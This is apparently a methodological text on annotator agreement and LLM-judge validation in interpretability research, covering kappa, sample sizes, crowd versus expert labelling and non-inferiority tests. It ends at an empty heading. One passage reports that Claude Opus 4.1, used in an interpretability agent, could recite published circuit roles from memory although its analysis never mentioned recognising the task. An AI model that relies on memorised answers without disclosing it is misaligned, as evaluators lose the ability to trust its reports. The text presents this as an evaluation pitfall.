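At an error rate of 13%, each yes multiplies the odds by 0.87/0.13, or 6.7, and each no divides them by 6.7. With β at 1%, two yeses and one no give a probability of 6%, but a majority vote would record a lizard. Three yeses raise the probability to 75%. The method uses these probabilities as labels without rounding them to yes or no.

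Oikarinen and colleagues tried two choices of β. A fixed value of 1% for every image did about as well as majority voting, and slightly better with more labels. Using SigLIP's prediction for each image gave similar accuracy at about a fifth of the cost. For the study in their 2025 paper, they used 90 images for each neuron and description, with two workers per image, at a cost of $0.72. Their tests suggested that the estimated correlation would be off by about 16% on average with the fixed β and 12% with SigLIP's predictions.

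The drawback of this saving is that the labels no longer come only from people. If SigLIP puts the probability of a lizard at 0.1%, the lowest value allowed, that probability rises to only 23% even when three workers all see one. Oikarinen and colleagues call the result a hybrid evaluation and also report figures with the fixed β. A study meant to measure human judgment should use the fixed version.

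The same approach works for attention heads if the study includes controls, which show how often annotators make each kind of error. In the earlier example, annotators saw a pattern in 95% of heads with a planted pattern and in 25% of scrambled heads. A yes therefore multiplies the odds that a head has a pattern by 0.95/0.25, or 3.8, while a no divides them by 0.75/0.05, or 15. If half of all heads have a pattern, two yeses and one no leave a probability of 49%. The majority vote for a pattern is then about as likely to be wrong as right, because these annotators say yes too easily, which makes a no much stronger evidence than a yes.

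### Measuring agreement

An agreement coefficient is an estimate too, and in small samples it is often a poor one. For two annotators, the approximate standard error of Cohen's kappa is

$$SE(\kappa)\approx\frac{1}{1-P_e}\sqrt{\frac{P_o(1-P_o)}{n}}$$

where n is the number of heads that both people labelled. Annotators A and B agreed on 88 of 100 heads in both of the samples described earlier, so the square root is 0.0325 each time.

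| Sample | Kappa | Standard error | 95% interval | Heads needed for a margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the labels are "pattern" | 0.76 | 0.065 | 0.63 to 0.89 | 163 |
| 91% of the labels are "pattern" | 0.27 | 0.198 | −0.12 to 0.66 | about 1,500 |

When most heads get the same label, 100 heads are too few to distinguish chance-level agreement from fairly good agreement. A margin of error of 0.1 would require more heads than Pythia 6.9B has. Including more heads without patterns is far easier, and it lowers P_e, the agreement expected by chance.

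The formula treats P_e as a known number, so it is rough when labels are very lopsided or samples are small. A bootstrap that resamples whole heads is better, though it is also rough if only three heads in the sample have two "no pattern" labels.

More annotators help as well, but less than the number of pairs suggests. Five people form ten pairs, which share the same heads and the same people. For roughly bell-shaped scores, the standard error of an intraclass correlation r is about

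$$(1-r)\,\bigl(1+(k-1)r\bigr)\sqrt{\frac{2}{k(k-1)(n-1)}}$$

If r is 0.5 and every annotator scores 100 latents, going from two annotators to five reduces the standard error from 0.075 to 0.048 but takes 500 scores instead of 200. With only about 200 scores, two annotators on 100 latents, three on 67 and five on 40 all give a standard error between 0.07 and 0.08.

The main reason to use more than two annotators is to learn why they agree or disagree, rather than to gain precision. Two annotators provide only one pair to compare, and if they share an office, their agreement may come more from working together than from the task. When they disagree, the researcher can't tell which of them is unusual. With five annotators, the researcher can compare all ten pairs and see whether one person accounts for most of the disagreement.

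### More items or more annotators

Researchers who evaluate AI models by human ratings face the same choice, and their published advice conflicts.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translations from professional translators, seven for English–German and six for English–Chinese. For each document, three translators rated every system's translation. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings. They measured how often a repeat study would rank the systems in the same order wherever the original study had found a significant difference.

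For a fixed number of ratings, they recommend one rating per item and as many items as possible. They also recommend giving all raters the same workload and having the same person rate every system's version of a given document.

Their figures show why noisy ratings can be good enough for an average. Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. When two raters ranked the systems on a single document, tau averaged only 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. When the rankings covered all the documents that both had rated, it rose to 0.69 for German and 0.85 for Chinese. These raters would be a decent source for ranking systems, even though their labels for individual documents would be poor.

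Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They simulated ratings from a large pool of people and from two AI models, one matching the people's ratings as closely as possible and the other slightly less closely. They checked whether a significance test could detect the difference between the models. For many common metrics, five to ten ratings per item weren't enough. With the total number of ratings fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item could make the result more reproducible than collecting fewer.

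The two datasets that Homan and colleagues describe in most detail, both about offensive or toxic posts, have only five ratings per item. They acknowledge that the behaviour of the other 95 simulated people comes from an assumed distribution.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, avoid that assumption by resampling real ratings. They also drop the assumption that each item gets a fresh set of raters, because in practice one person rates many items and brings the same habits to all of them. In DICES, one of their datasets, the same 123 people rated all 350 conversations for safety.

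In a test on 5,000 ratings, resampling raters separately for each conversation, as if every conversation had its own raters, gave a p-value of 0.019 for the difference in accuracy between two simulated models. Keeping the same raters across conversations gave a p-value of 0.045. The first method makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Treating every label as if it came from a new person divides the annotators term, V(annotators), by nk instead of k. For 138 heads and five annotators, that mistake would shrink the standard error from 0.057 to 0.035.

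In Pandita and colleagues' study, the best number of raters per item depends heavily on the metric. Accuracy uses only the most common answer for each item, while mean absolute error compares the full spread of answers. The table gives the smallest tested budget that reached significance and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget.

| Dataset and resampling | Accuracy | Mean absolute error |
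|---|---|---|
| DICES, same raters across items | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |
| DICES, new raters for each item | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 40 per item |
| Toxic comments, raters kept within batches | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 20 per item |
| Toxic comments, new raters for each item | 500 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 9 per item |

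Pandita and colleagues recommend that people who build evaluation datasets seriously consider using more annotators per item. But their own results are mixed, since one rating per item was best for measuring accuracy on the toxic comments.

### What carries over to experts judging heads

The warning about repeated annotators applies to interpretability studies too, and probably matters more there, because the results of a study with five annotators depend much more on each person's habits than the results of one with 123.

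The large numbers of raters per item are not suited to estimating the share of heads with a pattern. At 100 ratings per item, 1,000 ratings cover only ten items. That can be enough to compare two models on the same ten conversations, particularly in a simulation where one model is slightly worse everywhere. But in the running example, a sample of ten heads would give a standard error of 12 percentage points, however many people rated each head.

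People also disagree about offensiveness for reasons that no instructions could remove, and a researcher may want to record the full range of views. But when a study gives annotators a written rule for judging heads, such as the MAPS requirement that a pattern appear in at least 20 of 30 mappings, those who apply it differently are mostly making errors or interpreting the rule differently. A clear rule should therefore reduce V(annotators), but only a study with overlapping labels can confirm this.

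Riley and colleagues' translators are a closer match for graduate students judging heads, since both are small groups of trained people doing a demanding task. Riley and colleagues' advice suits a comparison of two description methods. One annotator can judge both descriptions of a head, while a second annotator judges different heads. The advice is less suitable for a single overall percentage, where an annotator's strictness doesn't cancel out. Riley and colleagues also caution that other tasks may have different kinds of noise.

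A sensible default for estimating a share is to divide most of the heads equally among about five annotators, with one annotator per head, and have all of them label a random subset of at least 50 heads. If only two experts are available, both should label as many of the same heads as they can, and the paper should make a narrower claim.

### Sixteen people and two latents

Some studies have plenty of annotators but very few components. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) reports a user study on sparse autoencoders for images. The study kept the answers of 16 of its 21 participants. Each person judged the same two latents, one that responds to tree branches and one that responds to water.

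For each latent, participants saw five images divided into 16 patches, with a low, medium or high activation marked on each patch, and wrote down what the latent seemed to respond to. They then predicted the activation of every patch in ten more images. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

| Latent | Average score | Standard deviation between people | Standard error of the average |
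|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Water | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

The averages are fairly precise for these two latents but provide almost no evidence about others. Chiaburu and colleagues chose both from among the most active latents, and even two drawn at random would have given a very imprecise estimate for latents in general. With the variances from the running example, the standard error for the share of heads with a pattern is 0.28 when 16 annotators all judge the same two heads. It falls to 0.11, for the same amount of work, when each annotator judges two of 16 heads and every head gets two labels.

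Chiaburu and colleagues checked whether a language model's scores on the same task rise and fall with people's. The correlation was 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The interval is wide because it is based on 14 images, and recruiting more participants would do little to narrow it.

They also removed participants whose explanations of both latents were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know". Some of those people may have been careless, but someone who finds a latent hard to interpret would also be likely to answer this way. If the five missing participants had scored zero, the averages would be 0.39 and 0.48.

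The survey used only two latents to limit the time it took. It took 25 minutes on average, and at that pace, 138 latents would take each person almost 29 hours. A task this demanding is a good reason to give different people different latents, with some overlap.

### Experts and crowd workers

Crowd workers are good enough when the question concerns something most people can recognise. In *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) recruited 110 people online for a study of ten neurons in an image model. Participants typed short answers naming what they saw in each picture, with 20 to 30 people for each type of image. Nobody failed the attention checks. Agreement was 0.79 on ordinary photographs, counting synonyms and small misspellings as matches.

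Agreement fell to 0.21 on synthetic images that an algorithm had optimised to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. These images look like abstract swirls. Since the same pool of people agreed well about photographs, the low agreement is more likely due to the images than to careless workers. Hiring experts would probably not have helped, because knowing about neural networks doesn't help someone recognise a fire in an image that doesn't look like one.

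Experts are necessary when recognising the pattern takes specialist knowledge. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over more complex ones that require domain knowledge, and that some comparisons may need domain experts. Suppose a latent responds to abbreviations of amino acids, and nine out of ten crowd workers see only random letters. A majority vote of three workers will then be wrong 97% of the time. If workers instead make independent slips 13% of the time, a majority vote of three is about as accurate as one expert who is wrong 5% of the time, and may well be cheaper.

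Annotators' expertise has to match the material. For a head that maps German verbs to their past participles, reading German matters more than understanding transformers. Training in interpretability is more useful when annotators have to apply a technical definition or judge how a component affects the model's output. Annotators may need both for a list of token mappings, since it can contain word fragments, code and several languages.

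A small pilot can show whether a particular task needs experts. Two experts and a group of crowd workers label the same controls, including some planted patterns that need specialist knowledge. If the crowd's majority vote does about as well as the experts on each kind of control, the researcher can use the crowd. If it fails only on the specialist controls, the researcher can send specialist subjects to experts and everything else to the crowd.

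Researchers can also divide the work by task. An expert can read a head's mappings and write a precise description that explains any technical terms. Crowd workers can then check the description against one input at a time, as they did for Oikarinen and colleagues.

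## What high and low agreement mean

Papers often present agreement between annotators as evidence that a component is interpretable. That conclusion needs several premises:

1. The annotators gave matching labels more often than chance would produce.
2. They did so because each of them independently found the same thing in the evidence.
3. Other competent annotators would find it too.
4. The evidence represents what the component does.
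5. A person who can label that behaviour correctly understands the component, in whatever sense the study claims.

An agreement coefficient measures only whether the labels match more often than chance. It describes the whole set of labels rather than any one component. If two annotators agree that 50 heads have a pattern and that another 50 have none, kappa is 1 even though half of the heads are uninterpretable.

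### Lenient rules and prior knowledge

Annotators can agree because the rule for a positive label is easy to satisfy. In the study of feed-forward keys by Geva and colleagues, a pattern had to occur in at least three of 25 texts, and annotators found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys. If a property, such as mentioning a sport, occurs in 5% of all texts, three or more of 25 random texts will share it 13% of the time. If there are 20 such properties that an annotator might notice, and they occur independently, 93% of random sets of 25 texts will show at least one "pattern". Two annotators would agree about nearly all of these sets. If they labeled every set positive, chance agreement would also be 100%, and kappa would be undefined (0/0).

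The MAPS rule of 20 out of 30 mappings is much stricter. A property that occurs in 5% of mappings would almost never reach that threshold by chance, although a vague description such as "common words" still might. Scrambled controls measure how often descriptions reach it by chance.

Prior knowledge can also produce agreement. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.1 in an automated system that explains the components of circuits. They found that the model could list from memory the heads in a well-known GPT-2 small circuit, along with their published roles, although its output during the analysis hadn't mentioned recognising the task. Two graduate students who have read the same paper on a circuit could also agree because they remember its findings. Hiding layer and head numbers makes this less likely.

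### Agreement before and after discussion

Many studies include a calibration stage, in which annotators label a batch independently, discuss their disagreements, clarify the categories and then label again. This is good practice, but agreement after the discussion measures something different from agreement before it.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report both in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, a study of why small language models fail benchmark questions. For each failure, they found the token where the answer went wrong and calculated how much each input token had pushed the model towards it. Two annotators then decided whether these scores revealed the cause of the failure, only a more detailed graph of the model's layers did, or neither did.

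| Stage | Benchmark | Cases | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | IFEval (following instructions) | 21 | 71.4% | 50% to 86% |
| Before discussion | MATH | 16 | 50.0% | 28% to 72% |
| Before discussion | EvalPlus (writing code) | 19 | 47.4% | 27% to 68% |
| After discussion | EvalPlus (writing code) | 34 | 88.2% | 73% to 95% |

The 88.2% covers only EvalPlus, so the right comparison is with 47.4%, not the 71.4% from IFEval. Tan and colleagues say that all the results in their main text use labels from after the discussion, but they don't report agreement after discussion for IFEval or MATH.

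They also don't say whether the 34 cases include the earlier 19. According to their main text, 19.6% of 270 EvalPlus failures, or 53 cases, were suitable for analysis. Since 19 and 34 add up to 53, the 34 were probably new. But another appendix lists only 19 suitable EvalPlus cases in total, so this isn't certain.

If all 34 cases were new, agreement rose by 41 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 15 to 62. The discussion would then have given the annotators a shared rule they could apply to unfamiliar cases. If the 34 included the original 19, and the annotators had settled all of those in the discussion, they would have agreed on only 11 of the 15 new cases, or 73%.

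All of these figures are raw agreement. If the three categories were equally common, the kappas for EvalPlus would be about 0.21 before the discussion and 0.82 after it. If the labels were split 70%, 20% and 10%, the kappas would be about −0.14 and 0.74. The annotators' agreement before the discussion may therefore have been no better than chance.

They also classified the type of failure, such as giving too little weight to a relevant word. Agreement on EvalPlus rose from 58.3% of 12 cases to 83.3% of 24. With so few cases, the rise could be due to chance.

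The 47.4% agreement is evidence that the original category definitions weren't clear enough for these two people to apply to code, and the 88.2% is evidence that they could apply them consistently after talking. Neither figure shows that a third person could do so, because some of what the two settled may be unwritten. To test that, the researcher can add their decisions to the instructions and ask someone who missed the discussion to categorize new cases using them.

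### Agreement between groups

Annotators from one lab may agree, even without discussion, because they took the same courses and read the same papers. In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) measured how far agreement within one group extends to another. They used a dataset in which people in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur labelled the emotions in the same videos of faces.

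Their statistic, cross-kappa, compares labels only between groups:

$$\kappa_x=1-\frac{d_o(X,Y)}{d_e(X,Y)}$$

As in Krippendorff's alpha, d_o is the observed disagreement and d_e is the disagreement expected by chance. If each group provides one label per item, cross-kappa equals Cohen's kappa.

A low cross-kappa can mean that the groups see different things, or only that both are noisy. To separate the two, Wong and colleagues divide by the agreement within the groups:

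$$\text{normalised }\kappa_x=\frac{\kappa_x}{\sqrt{\kappa_X\,\kappa_Y}}$$

This approximates the correlation that the two groups' average labels would have if there were no noise.

| Emotion | Groups | Kappa within each group | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
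| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

People in different cities agreed about sadness almost as much as people in the same city did. Each city also had a fairly consistent idea of what "contentment" meant, but the two cities' ideas had nothing in common, and a researcher with data from only one city could not have discovered this.

"Semantic pattern" could easily be a term like "contentment". Researchers studying attention heads can check this by asking at least two people from another lab to label a random subset of the same heads. With only one person's labels, they couldn't measure how well people in that lab agree with each other.

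### Thresholds

Researchers usually judge an agreement coefficient against a published scale. J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed the best-known one in a 1977 paper in *Biometrics*, and they admitted that its divisions were arbitrary. The last column below, which is not part of their scale, shows what the scale implies if half of the heads have a pattern and both annotators make independent errors at the same rate e. Kappa then equals (1 − 2e)².

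| Kappa | Landis and Koch's label | Error rate of each annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | – |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | 28% to 50% |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | 18% to 28% |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | 11% to 18% |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | 5% to 11% |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect | Up to 5% |

Klaus Krippendorff set stricter cut-offs for alpha in his textbook *Content Analysis*, first published in 1980. He advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8. In the same simple case, an alpha of 0.8 corresponds to an error rate of about 5%, and 0.667 to about 9%.

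There is a good argument for fixed thresholds. A researcher who commits to one in advance can't later excuse an agreement score of 0.45 because the task was difficult. A threshold also gives researchers a reason to improve vague instructions before collecting thousands of labels. Without an accepted standard, people may stop measuring agreement at all. Wong and colleagues point out that some of the most cited datasets in machine learning, including ImageNet, never reported it. However, they blame the decline in reporting on the rigidity of Landis and Koch's scale, because many worthwhile tasks can't reach the usual minimum of 0.6.

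No single threshold suits every task. Agreement on whether online comments are toxic is typically only 0.2 to 0.4. Kappa also depends on prevalence. If 97% of attention heads had a pattern, annotators with a 5% error rate would have a kappa of only about 0.3. Interpretations of the same value differ too. Landis and Koch call 0.7 "substantial", while Krippendorff considers it fit only for tentative conclusions. James notes that researchers in psychology and medicine often require an intraclass correlation above 0.75 to call reliability strong.

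Reporting a single Landis and Koch category can also suggest more precision than the data support. In the earlier example of 100 heads with lopsided labels, kappa was 0.27, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.66, which spans five of the six categories.

The consequences of an error are probably the most important consideration. A researcher who only uses the labels to choose heads for further experiments loses an afternoon to a wrong "pattern" label. But if a developer uses them to decide which latents to monitor for signs of deception, a wrong "no pattern" label could leave a dangerous latent unmonitored. Krippendorff wrote that the standard for agreement should depend on the consequences of drawing a wrong conclusion.

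Noisy labels still work well for some uses. When errors are random, the expected correlation between a label and another variable is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the label's reliability. Suppose the true correlation between whether a head has a pattern and its effect on the model's output is 0.50. Labels with a reliability of 0.8 would give a correlation of 0.45, and labels with a reliability of 0.667 would give 0.41. Even a reliability of 0.4, far below Krippendorff's minimum, would give 0.32.

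Wong and colleagues propose comparing the main group's internal agreement with that of a group the researcher trusts, such as experts, instead of judging it on a universal scale. The trusted group labels a random subset of the same items. If the main group's agreement is much higher than the experts', its members may have colluded, or the instructions may have oversimplified the task. If it is much lower, the instructions may be vague, some annotators may be unqualified, or the group may simply be more diverse. If the two are similar, cross-kappa shows whether the groups also agree with each other. Because both groups label the same items, the comparison largely avoids the problem of prevalence.

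However, the comparison can't show that the labels are good enough. For the emotion "contemplation", the normalised value for Mexico City and Budapest was 0.90, but kappa within the two cities was only 0.05 and 0.12, so the groups were similar mainly in that both were unreliable. Dividing by such low kappa values also makes the normalised value unstable.

Using both approaches therefore makes sense. Before labelling, the researcher can decide what error rate is acceptable and work out the corresponding kappa for the expected share of patterns. A second group of annotators can then show whether the agreement extends beyond the first.

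### Why annotators disagree

A low coefficient alone is not enough to identify why annotators disagreed. For "contemplation", kappa was 0.75 among annotators in Kuala Lumpur and 0.05 among those in Mexico City. Both groups used the same videos, platform and labelling form, so the difference must come from the annotators. Most studies have only one group, so they can't make this comparison and need other checks to find the cause.

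| Cause | Same annotator relabels the heads | Yes-rates | Most useful further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component has several functions | Mostly the same answers | Usually similar | Ask each annotator whether the other's description also fits |
| Annotators have different thresholds for "clear" | Mostly the same answers | Different | See whether the disagreements go in one direction |
| The instructions are vague | Answers may change on cases the instructions don't cover | Similar or different | Ask for the rule behind each disputed label |
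| An annotator is careless | Answers change even on easy heads | Often extreme or close to 50% | Include controls with obvious answers |

Comparing yes-rates takes almost no work. Suppose that in both cases below, annotators A and B agree on 76 of 100 heads, judging that 48 have a pattern and 28 have none.

| | Only A sees a pattern | Only B sees a pattern | Yes-rates | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
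| Different thresholds | 22 | 2 | 70% and 50% | 0.52 |
| No difference in threshold | 12 | 12 | 60% and 60% | 0.50 |

The kappas are almost the same but have different causes. When A says yes in 22 of the 24 disagreements, A is clearly more lenient. Given how often each annotator says yes, they could have agreed on at most 80 heads, and they came close to that. Defining the threshold for a yes more precisely would remove most of these disagreements. It would help little when the disagreements split evenly.

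Relabelling shows how much of the disagreement between annotators is noise. Each annotator labels a random subset again a few weeks later, in a new order and without seeing their earlier answers. If annotators A and B each repeat 95% of their own labels but agree with each other on only 76%, they have stable, different views. If they repeat only 76% of their own labels, noise is enough to explain their disagreement. Annotators may remember some of their answers, so the test tends to overstate their consistency.

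The causes of low agreement can overlap. Imagine a head with 12 mappings from countries to capitals, 12 from verbs to their past tenses, and six that fit neither group. Under the MAPS rule, annotator A may say there is no pattern because neither group reaches 20, while annotator B counts all 24 and says there is one. The head has two functions, and the instructions don't cover that case. Adding annotators would only show how many people read the rule each way. A better fix is to decide whether patterns can be combined, add the decision to the instructions, and test the new version on other heads.

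Careless work is easiest to detect with controls that any attentive person would get right. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used this method in a large study of vision models, along with several other checks. They excluded crowd workers who:

- got more than one of five easy trials wrong
- spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions
- finished in under 135 seconds or took more than 2,500
- chose the same position on the screen in over 90% of trials

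They recruited only experienced workers with an approval rate of at least 99%, but still rejected 43% of about 133,000 responses. For about 35%, the reason was something other than a worker taking part more than once.

Any one of these checks is weak. Each trial had two possible answers, so someone guessing at random would get at least four of five easy trials right 19% of the time. With ten easy trials and a pass mark of eight, a guesser would pass 5% of the time. Researchers should set such rules before looking at the results, and the easy trials should be obvious even to someone who finds the real ones confusing.

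### A published label that failed a test

Removing the causes of disagreement improves reliability, but reliable labels can still be wrong. Haklay and colleagues tested their automated system against published circuits, including one in a small language model, Pythia-160M. The researchers who traced that circuit had called head 2.6 (layer 2, head 6) a previous-token head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The system didn't consistently find that behaviour.

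To find out which was right, Haklay and colleagues ran the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of text. The previous token received the most attention in 42% of cases, with a 95% interval from 34% to 50%. That is far more often than would happen by chance in all but very short passages, so the original label had some basis. But using it to predict where the head attends most in ordinary text would give the wrong answer more often than the right one.

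The label came from a study of one task, the one about John, Mary and the milk. The head might behave as described on those prompts but differently on others. Experts who have seen only the task's prompts could therefore agree that it is a previous-token head in general, without any evidence that the label holds beyond that task.

In another case, the label seems to have failed even on the task it came from. The task requires a model to remember which object is in which box, and researchers had labelled 40 heads in LLaMA-7B as fetching the correct object. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples, measuring how often each head attended most to the correct object, how often its output most strongly promoted a wrong one, and how often replacing its contribution made the correct answer more likely. Some heads didn't behave as the label implied. The label may well fit the group as a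 whole, but it could mislead a reader who looks up a single head.

An evaluation that treats published labels as the answer key will count findings that contradict those labels as mistakes by the new annotators. When annotators disagree with an expert, evaluators should check the disagreement with a measurement where possible.

### Prediction as evidence of validity

A prediction task has this measurement built in. If 30 people share a misconception about a component, they will agree perfectly and score badly.

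*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports one of the largest studies of this kind, covering 767 units (individual neurons or channels) in nine vision models. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. They then saw two new images, one of each kind, and chose the one that matched the strongly activating set. Random guessing would be right half the time. Thirty people judged each unit.

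People were right about 80% of the time when the examples were natural photographs, and accuracy varied little between models. Synthetic images optimised to activate the unit helped less. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

People can be right 80% of the time without agreeing much, so low agreement alone doesn't invalidate an accuracy result. If everyone has an independent 80% chance of being right on every trial, two people will give the same answer 68% of the time. With the correct answer equally likely to be either image, kappa is 0.36, which is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale. If everyone is instead always right on the same 60% of trials and guesses at random on the rest, accuracy is still 80%, but kappa is 0.60.

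However, accuracy depends heavily on which images people judge. The 80% comes from the easiest version of the task, where the two new images were among the most extreme in the dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment for two of the models with the same examples but less extreme new images, taken from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations (still very strong) and the corresponding point at the low end. Accuracy fell sharply with natural examples and almost to chance with synthetic ones. Accuracy fell further at the 95th percentile, and units that were easy to interpret in the original task often weren't in the harder ones.

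Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no distinct cluster of extreme images. This makes it less likely that moderately activating images reflect a separate function that the examples never showed, although a unit could still respond to two things at overlapping strengths. The more natural interpretation is that people had learned to recognise what activates a unit most strongly, and that this told them much less about the rest of its behaviour.

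The task also requires less understanding than the word "interpretable" suggests. Participants only had to choose which set of examples an image fitted better, so they could succeed by noticing a similar colour or texture without being able to say what the unit responds to. As with latents, predicting a unit's activations doesn't reveal its effect on the model's output.

A study like MAPS could easily add a prediction task. For each head, the annotator would read GPT-4o's description and see an input token that wasn't among the 30 used to write it. The annotator would then choose among four output tokens, one from the top of the head's own row for that input and three from other heads' rows for the same input. Guessing would be right 25% of the time and would give nine or more correct answers out of 20 only 4% of the time.

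Half of the input tokens could be the next most salient ones for that head, and the other half random draws from the vocabulary. If annotators scored 80% on the salient tokens and 30% on the random ones, the description would capture the head's strongest mappings well but be almost useless for the rest of its matrix.

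## When human agreement is used to validate an LLM judge

Human labels are slow to collect, and sparse autoencoders often have tens of thousands of latents. Many studies therefore use people only to check an LLM judge, a language model that labels items in place of human annotators. People and the judge label the same small sample, and if their labels agree well enough, the researchers use the judge to label the rest.

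Validating an LLM judge by its agreement with humans depends on two conditions that a single agreement figure can't establish: the judge's errors must be too few or too evenly spread to change the study's result, and the judge must be no worse on items outside the sample that humans rated.

### Four validations from 2026

Khan and colleagues built an agent called HYVE that explains the components of a circuit. They ran it with four different language models on 163 components from 84 small circuits whose workings are known. Two LLM judges compared each explanation with a reference and scored it as wrong, partly correct or correct. They also judged whether the agent had worked out what the whole circuit does. To check the judges, two graduate students scored the 68 explanations of 17 of the components, plus 40 descriptions of whole circuits, without knowing which model had written each one.

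*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes parts of mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has several parallel subnetworks, or units, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. An LLM judge reads a description of when the router picks a unit, then decides whether any highlighted token in a short text fits the description. Two people made the same judgment for 150 texts, six for each of 25 units.

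*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that predicts which of 15 unseen texts will activate a latent. It checks the judge against three annotators' predictions for 30 latents.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent explain how the inputs that activate a latent relate to the words it promotes. For example, a latent might activate on "cat" and make the model more likely to write "cute". A judge scored each explanation from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a pass. A language model also labelled the relation as equivalent, a shift (as from cats to cuteness) or a break (no coherent connection). Two researchers rated and labelled 40 latents.

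| Study | Agreement between people | Agreement between judge and people | What the judge went on to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Kappa 0.83 for components, 0.96 for whole circuits | Kappa 0.76 and 0.80 | 652 component explanations, 336 circuit descriptions |
| Lasy and colleagues | 80.7%, kappa 0.487 | 85.7%, kappa 0.602 | Units in several layers of two models |
| Jin and colleagues | Not reported | 97.3% match, score correlation 0.74 | 128 latents from each autoencoder, across five methods |
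| Liu and colleagues | Pass or fail: 92.5%, kappa 0.826. Relation: 70.0%, kappa 0.576 | Pass or fail: 95.0% and 92.5%. Relation: not reported | 250 latents |

The kappa of 0.96 can't be right for 40 yes/no ratings. If two people agree on all 40, kappa is 1, and with one disagreement it is at most 0.95. Khan and colleagues also report 0.963 for an earlier set of 62 ratings, so they may have carried that figure over. In the earlier set, kappa between the judges and the students was 0.86.

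Both kappas from Liu and colleagues measure agreement between the researchers, so only the pass rates validate the judge. It matched one researcher on 38 of 40 latents and the other on 37. But the Wilson interval for 37 out of 40 is 80% to 97%, and the sample was stratified to include low, middle and high scores, which makes good agreement easier to achieve than in a random sample, where more scores would be close together.

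The relation labels have less support. According to the paper's abstract, 70.7% of latents with reliable descriptions at both ends have a relation other than "equivalent". That figure comes from a language model's labels, which the report of the human study doesn't compare with the researchers' labels. The researchers disagreed with each other on 12 of the 40 latents.

### No significant difference is not equivalence

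Lasy and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between human–human and human–judge agreement, and they take this as support for using the judge. But a small study can miss a real difference, and with ten texts almost any judge would pass this test.

The paper gives standard deviations over repeated resampling of 7.0 points for human–human agreement and 5.0 points for human–judge agreement. These are roughly twice what 150 independent texts would give, perhaps because every six texts share a unit (the design effect again). Treating the two figures as independent, which is only a rough approximation, the judge's advantage of 5 points has a standard error of

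$$\sqrt{7.0^2+5.0^2}=8.6$$

and a 95% interval from −12 to +22 points. Suppose the judge really agreed with people 15 points less often than people agree with each other. A study this imprecise would still find no significant difference more than half of the time.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It comes from medicine, where researchers use it to show that a cheaper or safer treatment isn't much worse than the standard one. Before collecting labels, the researcher chooses a margin δ, the largest shortfall that would be acceptable. The judge passes only if the whole interval for

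$$\text{(human–judge agreement)}-\text{(human–human agreement)}$$

lies above −δ. With a margin of 5 points, the RouterInterp judge does not pass, because the interval extends to −12. This doesn't mean the judge is bad. The best estimate is still that it agrees with people slightly more than they agree with each other, and the study is too small to rule out the alternative.

If the two agreement rates were truly equal, the judge would need about 1,700 texts, roughly 11 times as many, to have just a 50% chance of passing. Those texts should come from more units. The interval should come from a bootstrap that resamples whole units and recomputes both rates each time, because both rates depend on the same texts and people.

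The margin should depend on how the judge will be used. A shortfall of 10 points may be harmless if the judge only has to rank two methods that differ by 30 points, but it would not be if they differ by 3.

Even a judge that passes may not be good enough, because human–human agreement can be low. Khan and colleagues also asked whether the agent's planned experiments would test its hypotheses. On this question, kappa was only 0.37 between the two students and 0.44 between the judges and the students. The reasoning in *RouterInterp* would justify using the judges here, but Khan and colleagues concluded that the question was too subjective and left it out of their benchmark's official metrics, which seems the better decision.

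A judge will agree with people more than they agree with each other if it is less noisy than they are. If two people each make independent errors on 11% of texts and the judge on 5%, the people agree with each other on 80% of texts and with the judge on 85%. These figures are close to those of Lasy and colleagues, so their judge may well be better than either annotator. But it could also share the annotators' mistakes, for example by accepting a text because it contains a word from the description, and the agreement figures would look the same.

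### What a high match rate can hide

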